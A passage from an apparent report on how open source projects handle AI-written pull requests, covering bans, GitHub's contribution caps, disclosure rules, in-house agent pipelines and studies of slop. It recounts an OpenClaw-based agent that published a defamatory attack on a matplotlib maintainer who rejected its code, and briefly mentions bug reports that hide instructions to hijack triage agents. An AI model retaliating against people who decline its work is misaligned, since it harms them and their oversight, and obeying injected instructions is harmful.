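About 21 per cent of these projects mainly prohibit AI, compared with the 14.9 per cent that forbid AI-written code in the later survey. The difference doesn't show that bans became less common, because Yang and colleagues found 30 of their 67 cases by following links from other projects' AI rules. They warn against using their figures to estimate how common each approach is. Even among the 40 projects that accept AI under conditions, 43 per cent prohibit some uses, such as submitting pull requests written entirely by AI.

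On 11 November 2026, a list called Open Source Says No named 22 projects with AI bans. The list is incomplete, since Hora and colleagues had already found 42 policies that forbid AI-written code. But it includes large projects such as the photo manager Immich, which has almost 119,000 stars, so well-known software has bans too.

RedMonk's *The Generative AI Policy Landscape in Open Source*, an industry analyst's survey of 86 organisations, also found that most formal policies permit AI. It reports that bans cluster in low-level system software, where reviewers have the least time. QEMU and NetBSD, which ban AI, fit that pattern, but LLVM and the Linux kernel are also low-level system software and allow it.

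There is also no good evidence yet of a trend. *AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop* (Hora and Robbes, 2026), an earlier study of 118 policies, found that 78 per cent allowed AI. The later survey presents the rise to 83.3 per cent as a sign that projects are not becoming more restrictive. However, the earlier study grouped together all policies that discouraged AI, even the social network Mastodon's statement that it does "not encourage" AI-assisted work, while the later one counted only policies that forbid it. That change and the larger sample may each account for some of the increase.

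Some projects have loosened their rules on AI-written work, while others have tightened them. NetBox, a tool for documenting computer networks, dropped its ban on AI-written pull requests and added guidance for agents. In August 2026, the search engine Meilisearch was asking contributors to disclose AI use, but by 11 November it refused AI-written work from outsiders. Of 92 dedicated AI policy files that Hora and colleagues tracked, 84 dated from 2026, and maintainers had already revised about half.

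### GitHub's controls

A written policy works only if somebody enforces it. When tldraw, a drawing tool, began automatically closing all outside pull requests, its maintainers described this as a temporary measure until GitHub offered better ways to manage contributions. GitHub added several during 2026.

On 13 February, GitHub's *New repository settings for configuring pull request access* (2026) announced the least selective controls. Maintainers can turn off pull requests, which also hides existing ones, or accept them only from collaborators. Either setting blocks good outside contributions as well as low-quality AI work.

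In June, GitHub added a less drastic option, which limits how many pull requests each outsider can have open in a project at once. Someone at the limit can't open another until one of theirs is merged or closed. Drafts don't count, and maintainers can exempt people they trust. Pull requests that an AI agent opens count towards its user's limit, so running more agents doesn't get around it.

The cap limits the length of the queue more than the work of clearing it. With a limit of three, one person can submit up to six pull requests a day if each stays open for half a day on average, or three a week if each stays open for a week. Maintainers who close slop quickly therefore make room for more of it, unless they also ban the sender. Still, a cap of three would have stopped the account that opened 12 pull requests on DataFusion in under three hours after its third, at least until somebody closed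 one.

In August, GitHub extended its pull request cap so that an organisation can apply one limit to all its repositories (*Set pull request limits at the organization level*). The limit still applies separately to each project, so someone who sends one pull request to each of several hundred unrelated projects may never reach it. GitHub says it is exploring controls for this.

On 28 October, GitHub let maintainers exempt contributors from the cap automatically. Pipeline Mag's *Open Source Triages AI Slop by Sender, Not Code, and Newcomers Pay* (2026), an AI-generated article, describes the change. A contributor can qualify through the age of their account or the number of pull requests they have already had merged in that repository, so maintainers don't have to keep a list by hand. Pipeline Mag argues that the change favours established accounts over newcomers, whatever the quality of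 their code. The disadvantage is small if the cap is reasonable, because a newcomer with one good patch can still send it. An old account is weak evidence of good work, though, and previous merges in the same project are a better sign.

The evidence that these controls work comes mainly from GitHub. Its *How pull request limits are cutting down the noise* quotes maintainers of the AI agents AutoGPT and OpenClaw, and of Homebrew, which installs software on Macs. AutoGPT's Nicholas Tindle says the cap has made the team want to review pull requests again. Homebrew's Mike McQuaid says it lets the project keep accepting outside work at a level its maintainers can handle. These reviewers' accounts are credible, but GitHub chose them to promote its own feature. GitHub gives no before-and-after figures for review time, the share of useful pull requests, or the number of newcomers who gave up. It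 also sells Copilot, which writes pull requests, so it has a commercial interest in showing that projects can cope with them.

### Relying on honesty

Maintainers who refuse AI-written work have a strong argument against disclosure rules, because people lie, as some of Zig's contributors did. Yang and colleagues say little is known about how often people follow disclosure rules, and warn that contributors and agents can easily bypass rules that exist only as text.

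De Icaza uses this argument against bans, which encourage people to hide their AI use. A policy that only asks for disclosure gives them less reason to hide it. Deno, a program for running JavaScript, takes this approach. It doesn't penalise AI use, but its maintainers reject pull requests when they suspect that someone has concealed it. This only helps if contributors believe they won't be penalised for using AI. If reviewers are harsher on disclosed AI work, contributors are still better off hiding it when they're unlikely to get caught.

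Written policies may increase disclosure of AI use. Chen, Zimmermann and Trinkenreich studied 385 policies and, according to Hora and colleagues' summary, found that projects with AI policies had more disclosure and richer discussion during review. But projects that write policies may already have more attentive maintainers, and a rise in disclosure doesn't show how many people are still hiding their use of AI.

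Even honest contributors can get disclosure wrong, because projects ask for different things. Kafka, a data-streaming system, accepts a line naming the AI tool as co-author, while Requests, a Python library, makes contributors remove such lines. Many policies ask only about "significant" or "substantial" AI use without defining it, though Godot generally treats changes under 15 lines as trivial. All Things Open's *Assisted-by* describes the kernel's label as an emerging standard that Fedora, LLVM and others have adopted. But many policies still ask for disclosure elsewhere. The label goes in the commit message, and where policies specified a place for disclosure, Hora and colleagues found only 28 mentions of the commit message, compared with 68 of the pull request's description.

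Disclosure is probably most useful when contributors mean well. A reviewer who knows that AI wrote a difficult section can check it more closely and ask the contributor about it. Maintainers learn the least from disclosure about people who send slop in bulk, because those people have little to gain from admitting it, even though they waste most of maintainers' time.

Other conditions depend less on trust. PyTorch, a library for building AI models, requires every pull request to have a matching issue that is ready for work, and a maintainer can check this in seconds. The maintainers of Kornia, a computer-vision library, want contributors to paste in their test results. Contributors could fake the results, but a maintainer can rerun the tests. It is harder to check whether contributors understand their code, because they can get plausible answers from a chatbot.

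## The case for using the project's own agents instead of outside contributors

Some maintainers no longer try to find out what a contributor understands. They write code with AI every day and see little point in reviewing a stranger's AI-written patch when their own agents could produce a similar one. They refuse all code from outsiders, whether or not it was written with AI, but still ask for bug reports and ideas.

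### AI on both sides at tldraw

Steve Ruiz, the founder of tldraw, announced in January 2026 that the project would automatically close outsiders' pull requests. tldraw's code is public, but using it in production requires a licence key, so it isn't strictly open source, as Shigeoka notes in *From Policy Documents to Closing the Gate* (2026). Ruiz explains what led to the decision in *Stay away from my trash!* (2026).

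The first AI-written pull requests looked good and passed the tests, and tldraw merged some of them. Then Ruiz noticed that the senders almost always ignored the project's template, and that some abandoned large changes because they hadn't signed its contributor licence agreement, a legal form about the rights to the code. Their profiles showed dozens of pull requests across dozens of projects. Ruiz started cleaning up one or two patches with Claude, Anthropic's AI model, but kept thinking it would have been easier to generate the whole change from scratch.

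Later pull requests offered fixes for bugs that did not exist. Each one cited an issue on tldraw's own tracker that Ruiz had created with a command that made Claude expand a hasty note into a full bug report. Claude would turn a line about a menu that should stay visible into a detailed issue, often with a suspected cause and a proposed fix. When the note was too vague, Claude sometimes made up a bug or suggested a useless solution. Ruiz would then refine the issue or close it, but outsiders had begun giving these issues to their own agents, which wrote the code without checking whether the reports were accurate.

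Ruiz's vague tickets did no harm before AI because nobody would spend hours on one that just said "fix bug in sidebar". The AI-written versions looked like careful research, and outsiders could act on them with almost no effort. Somebody still had to decide whether each issue made sense, and Ruiz argues that the outsiders couldn't have done that.

A rule like PyTorch's, with a label for issues that a maintainer had checked, could have prevented this mistake. But Ruiz also doubts that outside code is worth having at all. Years earlier, Ruiz had added new arrowheads to Excalidraw, another drawing tool. Its maintainers closed the first attempt, and most of the work was agreeing on how people should choose an arrowhead. Ruiz writes that with today's agents, the code would have been "almost ceremonial" once they had agreed.

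GitHub soon began adding the controls tldraw had been waiting for. But according to Latent Space, Ruiz reaffirmed the policy five months after the announcement, citing changes in how the team writes code and in the security of outside contributions.

### What a stranger's patch saves

Ruiz thinks the value of outside code is now "probably less than zero". The break-even rule for reviewing suggests how this could happen. If maintainers already know about a problem and can get an agent to fix it, a stranger's patch saves them only the trouble of doing so. The relevant comparison is between the time each route takes to produce one useful change:

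(*g* + *c*) / *p*

Here *g* is the time maintainers spend directing whoever writes the patch. As before, *c* is the time they spend reviewing it, and *p* is the chance that it is useful. The numbers below are invented, and those for strangers' patches are the same as in the earlier example after AI agents arrive.

| Who writes the patch | *g* | *c* | *p* | Time per useful change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
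| Strangers | 0 | 1 hour | 0.15 | 6.7 hours |
| The project's own agents | 0.25 hours | 0.5 hours | 0.5 | 1.5 hours |
| A trusted regular contributor | 0 | 0.5 hours | 0.9 | 0.6 hours |

Given these numbers, the project should prefer its own agents to strangers, but it should still keep working with regular contributors. The maintainer of SilverBullet, a note-taking program, describes relying on a few contributors whose changes no longer need close review, and says this is one reason a single person can run such a large project.

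The comparison also assumes that the maintainers know about the problem, which is why these projects still want reports. OpenAI's *Contributing*, the guide for its coding agent Codex, argues that the hard parts are usually understanding a problem and choosing a solution, and that writing the code is comparatively easy "with the help of Codex itself". OpenAI sells Codex, so it has a reason to say this. As Shigeoka describes, OpenAI still accepted pull requests by invitation in January 2026, but under the current guide it accepts no outside code.

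Documenso, which makes software for signing documents, stopped accepting most outside pull requests in June 2026. Its *Why We're Pausing External Pull Requests* (2026) gives supply-chain attacks as the reason and doesn't mention AI. Documenso asks people for issues that read like specifications, with edge cases and examples.

Ladybird, a web browser in development, also stopped accepting public pull requests in June. In February, its founder, Andreas Kling, had described using coding agents to translate part of the browser into about 25,000 lines of Rust in two weeks, according to Slashdot's *Ladybird Browser Stops Accepting Public Pull Requests*. In *Changing How We Develop Ladybird*, Kling (2026) writes that a substantial patch used to show effort, which was a reasonable sign of good faith, and that this no longer holds. Zig's team has a similar worry, but it restricts AI so that patches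 still reveal something about the people who send them, while Ladybird's maintainers still use AI and no longer take patches from the public.

### An issue's path through Vercel's agents

Vercel, a company that sells web hosting and AI tools, maintains the AI SDK, a library for building applications on AI models. By late June 2026 the project had over 1,000 open issues and almost 800 open pull requests. *Building a software factory for AI SDK* (Grammel and Dodds, 2026) describes the agents that Vercel built in response. The project still takes outside pull requests, which the agents also process. But Lars Grammel, a Vercel engineer, advises other projects to consider trusting their own agents over the community's. Maintainers who keep using the same agent with the same instructions learn which bugs it fixes reliably.

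Each agent has one job:

1. One agent labels a new issue as a bug, a feature request or a documentation change, and gives its reasons.
2. If it is a bug, another agent tries to reproduce it. If it is a feature request, an agent checks that the feature is really missing and writes a specification.
3. A third agent writes the fix or feature and opens a pull request with evidence that it works.
4. A review agent checks whether the change is complete and rates risks such as side effects and slower performance.
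5. A person on the team reads the evidence and the code, and decides whether to merge.
6. After the merge, an agent adapts the change for older versions of the library. A person reviews those changes as well.

On 24 July, for example, a user asked for a way to exclude chosen websites from OpenAI's web search. An agent wrote a small test that failed because the option didn't exist. A second agent added the option and ran a live search to confirm it could block Wikipedia. The review agent approved the change and Grammel merged it. The version for an older release conflicted with existing code, and an agent pushed a fix 17 minutes later.

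To reproduce a bug, an agent may have to run a stranger's code, and the bug report may contain instructions meant to hijack the agent. Vercel therefore runs each agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment with limited network access and only the passwords and keys that the task needs. Projects that refuse outside code but let their agents read issues from outsiders need similar protection.

In this example, Grammel and Dodds's agents check whether a request is technically sound and fits the library's design. The only human decision the two describe is whether the project wants the feature, and it comes after the code is written. Deciding this late wastes little if code takes little effort to write, but a reviewer may find it harder to turn down a finished feature that arrives with a favourable assessment.

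### What the agents have achieved

After about four weeks, Vercel's agents were writing 25 to 35 per cent of the pull requests merged into the AI SDK each week. In July they accounted for more than 75 per cent of issue closures. The number of open issues fell 17 per cent, from 1,022 in late June to 844 by early August. The team also started adapting fixes for older versions, work it had often skipped because of the effort.

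Grammel and Dodds don't say what happened to the backlog of almost 800 pull requests, how much time reviewers spent, or how often the agents' changes caused new bugs. Without that information, readers can't tell whether the agents save time per useful change. Their account is also partly an advertisement, since the agents run on Vercel's paid services and the post ends with an offer to set up a similar system in one click.

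A project can also close many issues with very little fixing. Vercel used a related agent on Next.js, its framework for building websites, where maintainers closed 1,462 issues in under four weeks. *How we closed 1,500 GitHub issues in one month* (Hernanz, 2026) reports that 37 per cent of these were already fixed and 19 per cent were duplicates. Clearing them was still useful because they made current bugs harder to find. Only three were open again by early September, but people had just 14 days to ask for an issue to be reopened, and many who filed old reports may have stopped paying attention. Vercel now lets two agents close up to 25 issues a week without human involvement if both agree, though people still review every code change.

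Astro, a web framework owned by Vercel's competitor Cloudflare, offers better evidence of actual fixes. Phillips reports in *How we built a software factory to drive Astro's GitHub issue count* that the number of open issues fell from over 200 to about 30 without mass closures of old reports. Separate agents reproduce a bug, find its cause, check that the behaviour isn't intended, and write a fix. Astro's maintainers split up the steps because a single agent tends to force a fix even when there is no bug. The person who reported the bug then tries the fix in their own project, and the system opens a pull request only if they confirm that it works. This gives outsiders a useful role that doesn't involve writing code.

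Astro's agent has also made mistakes. While working on a series of related bugs, it kept changing the same condition in the code, which fixed the reported bug but broke other things that no test covered. It stopped after the maintainers added a comment explaining the condition. Phillips treats such failures as signs of unclear code, and says that making the code clearer helps people too.

### Paying for the agents

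AutoGPT welcomed GitHub's cap on pull requests, but it also shows why maintainers might still want outsiders' agents. AutoGPT engineer Nicholas Tindle describes the agents' pull requests as "somebody else paying for your compute" in GitHub's *Your contributors are AI-first now. Is your project?* At the time of the interview, in May, AutoGPT had about 150 open pull requests, many written by agents.

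AutoGPT tries to raise *p* by changing how outsiders' agents behave. Its maintainers first improved their guidelines and wiki, which the agents didn't read, and then put instructions beside the code, where agents look. The pull request template asks for a test plan, worded to prompt an agent to run the application and try the change. Backend code needs 80 per cent test coverage. Contributors must also sign a licence agreement through a browser login that agents have trouble completing, so a person has to get involved. Tindle says that almost every pull request now works, but that many don't fit the project's plans. Ruiz had the same complaint about code that passed its tests.

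The project's own AI tools have been harder to manage:

- One system tests a pull request by running the whole application with eight agents. It costs so much that AutoGPT now uses it only for very small or very large changes.
- Another agent commented whenever an automated test failed. The tests fail often, so the maintainers turned it off.
- Too many instruction files distracted the agents and made their work worse.

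None of these accounts gives a total cost, but OpenClaw's bill shows how high it can be. Three people developing this open source AI agent with about 100 coding agents used $1.3 million of OpenAI's services in 30 days, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenClaw creator burned through $1.3 million in OpenAI API tokens*. OpenAI employs OpenClaw's creator, Peter Steinberger, and paid the bill. Turning off a faster, more expensive mode would have cut it to about $300,000, according to daily.dev's *Peter Steinberger's 100 AI agents racked up $1.3 million in OpenAI tokens*.

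Investigating Next.js's 2,244 open issues at an average of 30 minutes each would take over 1,100 hours of agent time, though most projects would need far less. Vercel and Cloudflare can run agents on their own infrastructure, while volunteer maintainers have to pay or find a sponsor. OpenAI's *Codex for Open Source* offers selected maintainers six months of ChatGPT Pro and some credits for its models. If a project closed to outside contributors because of such an offer, it could be left with neither agents nor contributors when the offer ended.

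### Where new maintainers would come from

Ruiz learned how Excalidraw worked by contributing to it, and Kling says many of Ladybird's maintainers also started by sending patches to projects they cared about. Newcomers can no longer start that way at either project. Fred Schott, who created Astro, thinks it is dangerous to narrow a project to a few people, and asks what happens when they go on vacation. Losing future maintainers may also make software less secure.

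Companies such as OpenAI and Vercel can hire new maintainers and train them at work. Ladybird had more than 1,200 contributors before it closed to outside contributors, so it can choose new maintainers from people it already knows. A project that is closed from the start has no such group. Schott's newer project, Flue, is a framework for building agents. It automatically turns each outside pull request into an issue or a discussion, and its maintainers are still working out how to bring people in.

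Latent Space suggests that maintainers could find their successors through these discussions. A good discussion can show someone's judgement, but it is weaker evidence that they can maintain the code for years. Kling's point about patches also applies to comments, since a chatbot can write a thoughtful comment as easily as an agent can write a patch.

Craig McLuckie, who runs the software company Stacklok, told RedMonk that issues labelled as good first tasks used to attract ambitious young engineers, but now bring a flood of slop within 24 hours. Closing pull requests to outsiders stops the slop, but also keeps out any engineers who would have stayed with the project.

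A project can lose future maintainers and still have a lively community. Phillips feared that automated replies would distance Astro's maintainers from its users, but says the maintainers now talk to users more, mainly in chat and in discussions of new features. Phillips doesn't report what the users think. A project can also be useful to many people without letting them help write it. SQLite, a widely used database, accepts bug reports but no outside code.

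Maintainers can also use AI to help newcomers finish their work. In Altinity's *AI Agents, Open Source, and Modern Software Teams*, the maintainer Evan Rusackas describes cutting a backlog of 800 issues to 200 and working through a similar number of pull requests. Rusackas uses AI to resolve conflicts and fix failed tests in outsiders' patches, so people who don't know the project's procedures can still get their changes merged.

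## How large the burden of AI pull requests is

Many maintainers complain that strangers now send more AI-written pull requests than anyone has time to review, though maintainers disagree about what to do with them. Most of the evidence has come from maintainers describing their own projects, and those with the worst experiences have the most reason to write. Several studies from 2026 measure the problem across many projects.

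### Pull requests that maintainers label as slop

Raskin and colleagues identified the 1,786 slop pull requests by searching for maintainers' use of the word. Maintainers often add it to a pull request's title or attach a label such as "ai-spam". The search of 10,000 repositories ran to the end of July 2026 and returned 1,959 matches. Raskin read them and removed 173 false positives, such as pull requests in projects where "slop" meant something else. The remaining pull requests came from 1,074 accounts.

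The earliest of these pull requests dates from July 2024, and they stayed rare until the autumn of 2025. Contributors opened 62 in January 2026 and 342 in May. The number then levelled off, with 327 in June and 335 in July. Three months are too few to tell whether the growth has ended.

Maintainers merged 11 of the 1,786 pull requests, or 0.6 per cent. They closed nearly all the rest, half of them within about six hours. Raskin and colleagues cite a study in which projects merged 84.73 per cent of 166,884 pull requests from before AI coding tools. The gap is largely a result of the method, because maintainers have little reason to call a change slop if they want to merge it.

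Most flagged pull requests are small. The median one changes 37 lines in two files and receives one comment. If a maintainer needs ten minutes to recognise and close one, July's 335 took about 56 hours across all the affected projects. A working patch that nobody needs takes much longer, because a reviewer has to understand it before rejecting it. The maintainer may then close it politely without using the word "slop", so the count probably misses many of the cases that take the most time.

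The count also misses many low-effort pull requests. Only 76 of the 10,000 repositories had any flagged pull requests, and half of those had fewer than five. Maintainers of the other repositories may have received no slop, closed it without a label, or called it something else, so Raskin and colleagues treat their total as a lower bound. Two projects, transformers and the Python library click, account for about 42 per cent of the total. The growth is also less certain than it looks, because "AI slop" became a popular phrase during the same period, and maintainers may have begun to use it more.

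### The reasons maintainers give

Raskin and colleagues also read the discussions to find out why maintainers, or the bots they had set up, flagged or closed each pull request. Some had several reasons. These are the most common ones, along with two rarer ones that bear on the debate:

| Reason | Given by maintainers | Given by bots |
|---|---|---|
| None stated | 439 | 0 |
| Breaks the project's AI policy | 141 | 0 |
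| The changes make no sense | 122 | 0 |
| Looks AI-generated | 117 | 54 |
| Pointless change | 92 | 0 |
| Breaks other contribution rules | 88 | 79 |
| The author's profile | 82 | 12 |
| Duplicates another open pull request | 76 | 0 |
| Too little evidence of testing | 67 | 10 |
| Doesn't fix the problem | 64 | 0 |
| Fails to build | 42 | 0 |
| Objection to AI on principle | 9 | 0 |

The paper says that maintainers gave no reason for most flagged pull requests, but by its own count they gave none for 439, about a quarter of the total. Of those 439, 339 were in transformers and click. In the other 74 projects, about one flagged pull request in ten had no explanation. Raskin and colleagues suspect that tired maintainers stop explaining themselves, though some may have decided not to argue with people who send slop.

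Maintainers here rarely object to AI on principle, although such objections feature heavily in code-hosting platforms' announcements. More often, they object to something about the particular change. Projects can check for some faults automatically, such as failed builds and missing tests. An objection like "Looks AI to me" is harder to check and gives an honest contributor nothing to correct. Some projects soften this objection. For example, the bot for Refined GitHub, a browser extension, invites people who tested their change to add a screenshot or video.

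The same data shows that some common rules filter out little. Two-thirds of the flagged pull requests linked to an issue, so just requiring a link wouldn't have stopped those. Only 13.9 per cent disclosed AI use at the start, and another 1.6 per cent did so after a maintainer asked.

### More pull requests, and fewer merged

Afroz, Miller and colleagues (2026) measured how much the total volume has grown in *AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source*, using over 1.2 million pull requests from 294 popular projects. (A DDoS attack overwhelms a server with traffic.) They fitted a statistical model to weekly figures for 2023 and 2024, projected the figures for 2025 if the earlier pattern had continued, and compared the projection with the actual figures.

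| Contributors | Pull requests, compared with projection | Share merged, compared with projection |
|---|---|---|
| All | +6.8% | −1.1% |
| People who contributed to a project more than once | +6.9% | −3.5% |
| People who contributed only once | +5.8% | −18.2% |

The figures are relative changes. For one-time contributors, the share of pull requests merged was about nine percentage points below the projection, which implies roughly 41 per cent instead of 50. The small overall fall is hard to reconcile with the larger falls in both groups, since the mix of contributors barely changed. Each row comes from a separate model, so the rows don't have to add up, and small differences between them mean little.

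The 6.8 per cent increase came to about 520 extra pull requests a week, or fewer than two per project, which is far from a denial of service. One-time contributors accounted for about 25 of the 520, and repeat contributors accounted for the rest. The repeat contributors include the projects' own developers, who may have been using AI to write more code themselves. The increase also varied widely between projects. At Kibana, a data-visualisation tool, the weekly number rose from 364 in 2024 to 545 in 2025, a rise equal to about a third of the 520.

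Afroz and colleagues couldn't see who used AI, and they acknowledge that other changes in 2025 might explain the results. They tested their model for a false effect at the start of 2024 and found none for pull requests. Their data ends in December 2025, before most of the growth that Raskin and colleagues found, so it doesn't rule out a much larger increase in 2026, when DataFusion's tests began waiting hours to run.

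### How often projects merge agents' work

Projects merge most of the pull requests that coding agents submit, which suggests that most are not slop. *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review* (2026) examined 33,596 pull requests from five agents and found that projects had merged 71.5 per cent. The rate ranged from 43.0 per cent for GitHub's Copilot to 82.6 per cent for OpenAI's Codex. *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* (2026) found that projects had merged 76.80 per cent of closed pull requests from agents and 82.82 per cent of those from people.

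These averages reveal little about patches from strangers, because many people merge their own agents' work. *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful* (2026) reports that 77.51 per cent of merged agent pull requests were merged by the account that submitted them, compared with 57.63 per cent of merged human ones. A developer who asks an agent for a change and then accepts it raises the merge rate without taking an outside reviewer's time.

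*Merged, Not Measured* (2026) measures reviewers' judgement more directly by comparing 1,059 agent and 953 human pull requests reviewed by the same maintainers. Someone other than the author approved 35 per cent of the agsents' pull requests and 53 per cent of the human ones. About 95 per cent of the approved pull requests in each group were merged. The gap in approvals was wider at crewAI, which makes software for building agents. Other people approved 31 of 283 agent pull requests there and 205 of 284 human ones. At Airbyte, a tool for moving data, other people approved a larger share of agent pull requests than of human ones, because human authors usually merged their own changes without approval.

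Agents also work in different projects from people, and this can reverse a comparison. Barrak, Ksontini and Wehbe (2026), in *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?*, studied 349,156 pull requests that change the configuration of servers, networks and access rights. Overall, projects merged 78.9 per cent of human pull requests and 87.4 per cent of those where only traces in the commits gave the agent away. Within the same repository, however, these agent pull requests did 4.0 percentage points worse than human ones. An example with invented numbers shows how both results can be true:

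| | Merge rate in repository A | Merge rate in repository B | Where the pull requests go | Overall merge rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 95% | 60% | Half to each | 77.5% |
| Agents | 91% | 56% | 90% to A | 87.5% |

Agents do worse in both repositories but better overall, because most of their work goes to the one that merges nearly everything.

Disclosed agents did worse still. Barrak and colleagues found that their pull requests were 8.4 percentage points less likely to be merged than people's, even for the same type of change in the same repository. Reviewers may be harsher when they know an agent wrote the code. The gap may also reflect less human supervision, since disclosed pull requests often come from agents working under their own accounts.

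De Icaza has seen AI-written fixes improve at SwiftTerm, but *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found no clear overall trend in merge rates, which rose for Claude and Copilot and fell for Cursor and Codex. Studies from early 2026 describe agents that are now long out of date.

Merge rates don't measure the work of reviewing. Rahman and colleagues cite an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8 per cent more rounds of review for AI-generated code than for human-written code. Other reviewers appear to save time by looking less closely. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) compared reviewed pull requests within the same repositories. AI tools were the only reviewers of 57.63 per cent of the agents' pull requests. People were the only reviewers of 8.08 per cent, compared with 25.21 per cent of pull requests by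 human authors.

Reviewers may be looking less closely at code written without AI as well as AI-assisted code. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) followed more than 2,000 repositories of AI developers and AI-related projects. By June 2026, comments per thousand lines of code had fallen to 36 per cent of their early-2024 rate on AI-assisted pull requests and to 46 per cent on the others. A change in the kind of code people submit could explain part of the decline, but it suggests that maintainers may absorb extra work by giving each change less attention. If so, measuring their hours would understate the burden.

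### A shared pasture

Contributors benefit from submitting AI-written code that reviewers must then spend time checking. *AI Slop and the Software Commons* (Baltes, Cheong and Treude, 2026) compares this to the "tragedy of the commons", which the ecologist Garrett Hardin described in 1968. Each herder who adds an animal to a shared pasture keeps the whole profit but bears only a small part of the damage from overgrazing. Every herder therefore has a reason to add more, and together they ruin the pasture. In open source, the shared resource is the limited time of people who know enough to review the code.

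The three researchers take their evidence from their earlier study, *An Endless Stream of AI Slop* (2026), which analysed 1,154 developers' posts from threads in which people used the phrase "AI slop". Because of this selection, the posts show what annoyed developers complain about but can't show how common those problems are. One team reported 30 pull requests a day for six reviewers. Others blamed incentives that reward activity alone, such as the contribution graphs on GitHub profiles that job seekers want to fill.

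Unlike the herders in Hardin's pasture, who can't keep one another out, maintainers can close their projects to outsiders, as tldraw and Ladybird did. But open source is worse off in another respect, because someone who sends a patch to improve their profile may never need the project again, whereas herders lose their own grazing when the grass is gone.

This second difference also matters for the remedy. The political economist Elinor Ostrom showed that many communities avoided Hardin's tragedy by making and enforcing their own rules. Baltes and colleagues adapt those rules to software:

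- Every contributor, with or without AI, should say how they checked the change and provide evidence such as tests.
- Projects should ask for more evidence when a change is risky or reviewers are short of time.
- Reviewers should be able to request a walkthrough, in which the contributor explains the code.
- Penalties should start small and increase for people who repeatedly break the rules.
- Contributors should be able to appeal to a designated maintainer.

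Penalties that increase with each offence work best on repeat offenders. In Raskin and colleagues' data, most authors had one flagged pull request, although one had 52. Banning people after their first offence would have prevented fewer than half of the flagged pull requests. Evidence requirements apply before the first review, so they suit this pattern better, at least until agents learn to produce convincing evidence.

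### The attack on a matplotlib maintainer

Penalties are also hard to impose when nobody knows who is behind an account. In February 2026 an AI agent published an attack on Scott Shambaugh, a maintainer who had rejected its code. He describes what happened in a series of posts, *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*.

Shambaugh is a volunteer for matplotlib, a Python charting library with about 130 million downloads a month. Matplotlib requires that a person can show they understand any new code. An account called MJ Rathbun, which ran on the OpenClaw agent, submitted a pull request with a small performance improvement, and Shambaugh closed it as a matter of routine.

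The agent responded with a blog post of about 1,100 words that accused Shambaugh by name of prejudice and "gatekeeping", and said the maintainer had rejected the pull request out of insecurity and fear of competition. The agent had gone through Shambaugh's contributions to build a case for hypocrisy, searched the internet for personal information, and presented invented details as fact. It then linked to the post from the closed pull request. It later published an apology but left the original post online.

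The rejected change addressed an issue that matplotlib had set aside for beginners. Shambaugh had spent longer describing the problem and measuring the possible gain than it would have taken to fix it, in order to give a new contributor some practice. The maintainers later decided that the improvement depended too much on the machine, so they wouldn't have merged it from anyone. A beginner would still have learned something from the attempt, though some readers have seen a contradiction in saving the issue for beginners when their work would have been wasted too.

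The agent's operator came forward anonymously about a week later and called the project a "social experiment". The operator said they had told the agent to find and fix bugs in scientific software, and usually answered its questions about comments with messages like "you respond, dont ask me". They denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication. A file defining the agent's personality included the description "scientific programming God" and an instruction not to back down when it was right.

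No one has confirmed the operator's story. Shambaugh found that the agent was active on GitHub day and night for 59 hours and published the attack eight hours in, which suggests it was running on its own. He puts the chance that it acted without instructions at 75 per cent, that the operator directed or approved the attack at 20 per cent, and that a person was only pretending to be an agent at 5 per cent. 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* is more sceptical, pointing out that people had posed as agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents.

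After closing one pull request, Shambaugh spent hours writing a public reply to the attack that followed. Shambaugh estimates that about a quarter of the online comments sided with the agent. The news site Ars Technica then published, and later retracted, an article that attributed AI-generated quotations to Shambaugh. This is a single incident, and most rejections end quietly. Authors protested in only 4.1 per cent of the cases that Raskin and colleagues read. But maintainers who have heard about the incident have another reason to close pull requests without explanation.

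### What happens to honest newcomers

Newcomers to open source can look a lot like people who send slop, because they have little history, don't know the project's customs, and make mistakes. In transformers, a bot flags contributors for having a new GitHub account or for copying an unusual number of repositories within a day. Some maintainers also close pull requests because of the author's profile, for example when a new account opens several in quick succession.

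Judging people by the age of their account can save a project time now and still leave it worse off later. After agents arrive, the imaginary project from the earlier example gets 60 pull requests a month, nine of them useful. Suppose new accounts send 34 of the 51 useless ones and three of the nine useful ones. If the project closes everything from new accounts, it has 23 left to review, six of them useful. At one hour per review and five hours of value per useful change, its monthly result improves from a loss of 15 hours to a gain of seven.

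But the project has also turned away three people who sent useful work. If one in ten such people would have become regular contributors, each contributing 100 hours of work, the project has given up 30 hours of future work to save 22. The saving is visible within a month, but nobody notices a contributor who never came back. Afroz and colleagues warn that this kind of loss appears later than the saving. In their survey of 229 open source practitioners, 71 per cent said they would probably close submissions without review if they had obvious warning signs, while only 34 per cent said they would probably recruit more people to sort through submissions.

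The merge rate for one-time contributors has fallen, but it covers both honest beginners and people sending slop. *A Longitudinal Analysis of Good First Issue Practices and Newcomer Pull Requests* (2026) found that popular projects were offering fewer issues for beginners and merging a smaller share of newcomers' work. Merge rates held steady for new features and fell for most other kinds of task, so the study doesn't attribute the decline to any single cause. Newcomers' descriptions of their changes also became 57 per cent longer, with a jump around January 2023, soon after ChatGPT appeared. Merged and rejected pull requests had descriptions of similar length, so maintainers can no longer judge much about a contributor from a long description.

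A project that loses its casual contributors loses little code at first. Rahman and colleagues cite research that found casual contributors were almost half of the contributors to popular projects but made only 1.73 per cent of the commits. They also cite a survey of people whose pull requests had been rejected, in which about 30 per cent said the experience had discouraged them.

Reviewers in Rahman and colleagues' survey gave more weight to how newcomers take part in the current review than to their profiles. This is fairer than judging by account age, because someone with a day-old account can still answer questions and revise the code. But those conversations take maintainers' time.

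Allowing appeals is a safeguard that takes less work. Maintainers could still close suspicious work quickly, and people could get mistakes corrected. Only about 70 pull request authors in Raskin and colleagues' data protested, so hearing them out wouldn't have taken long. Some wrongly flagged beginners probably left without protesting, though, so projects would need to tell people that they can appeal.

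## Vulnerability reports: from false to accurate, and still too many

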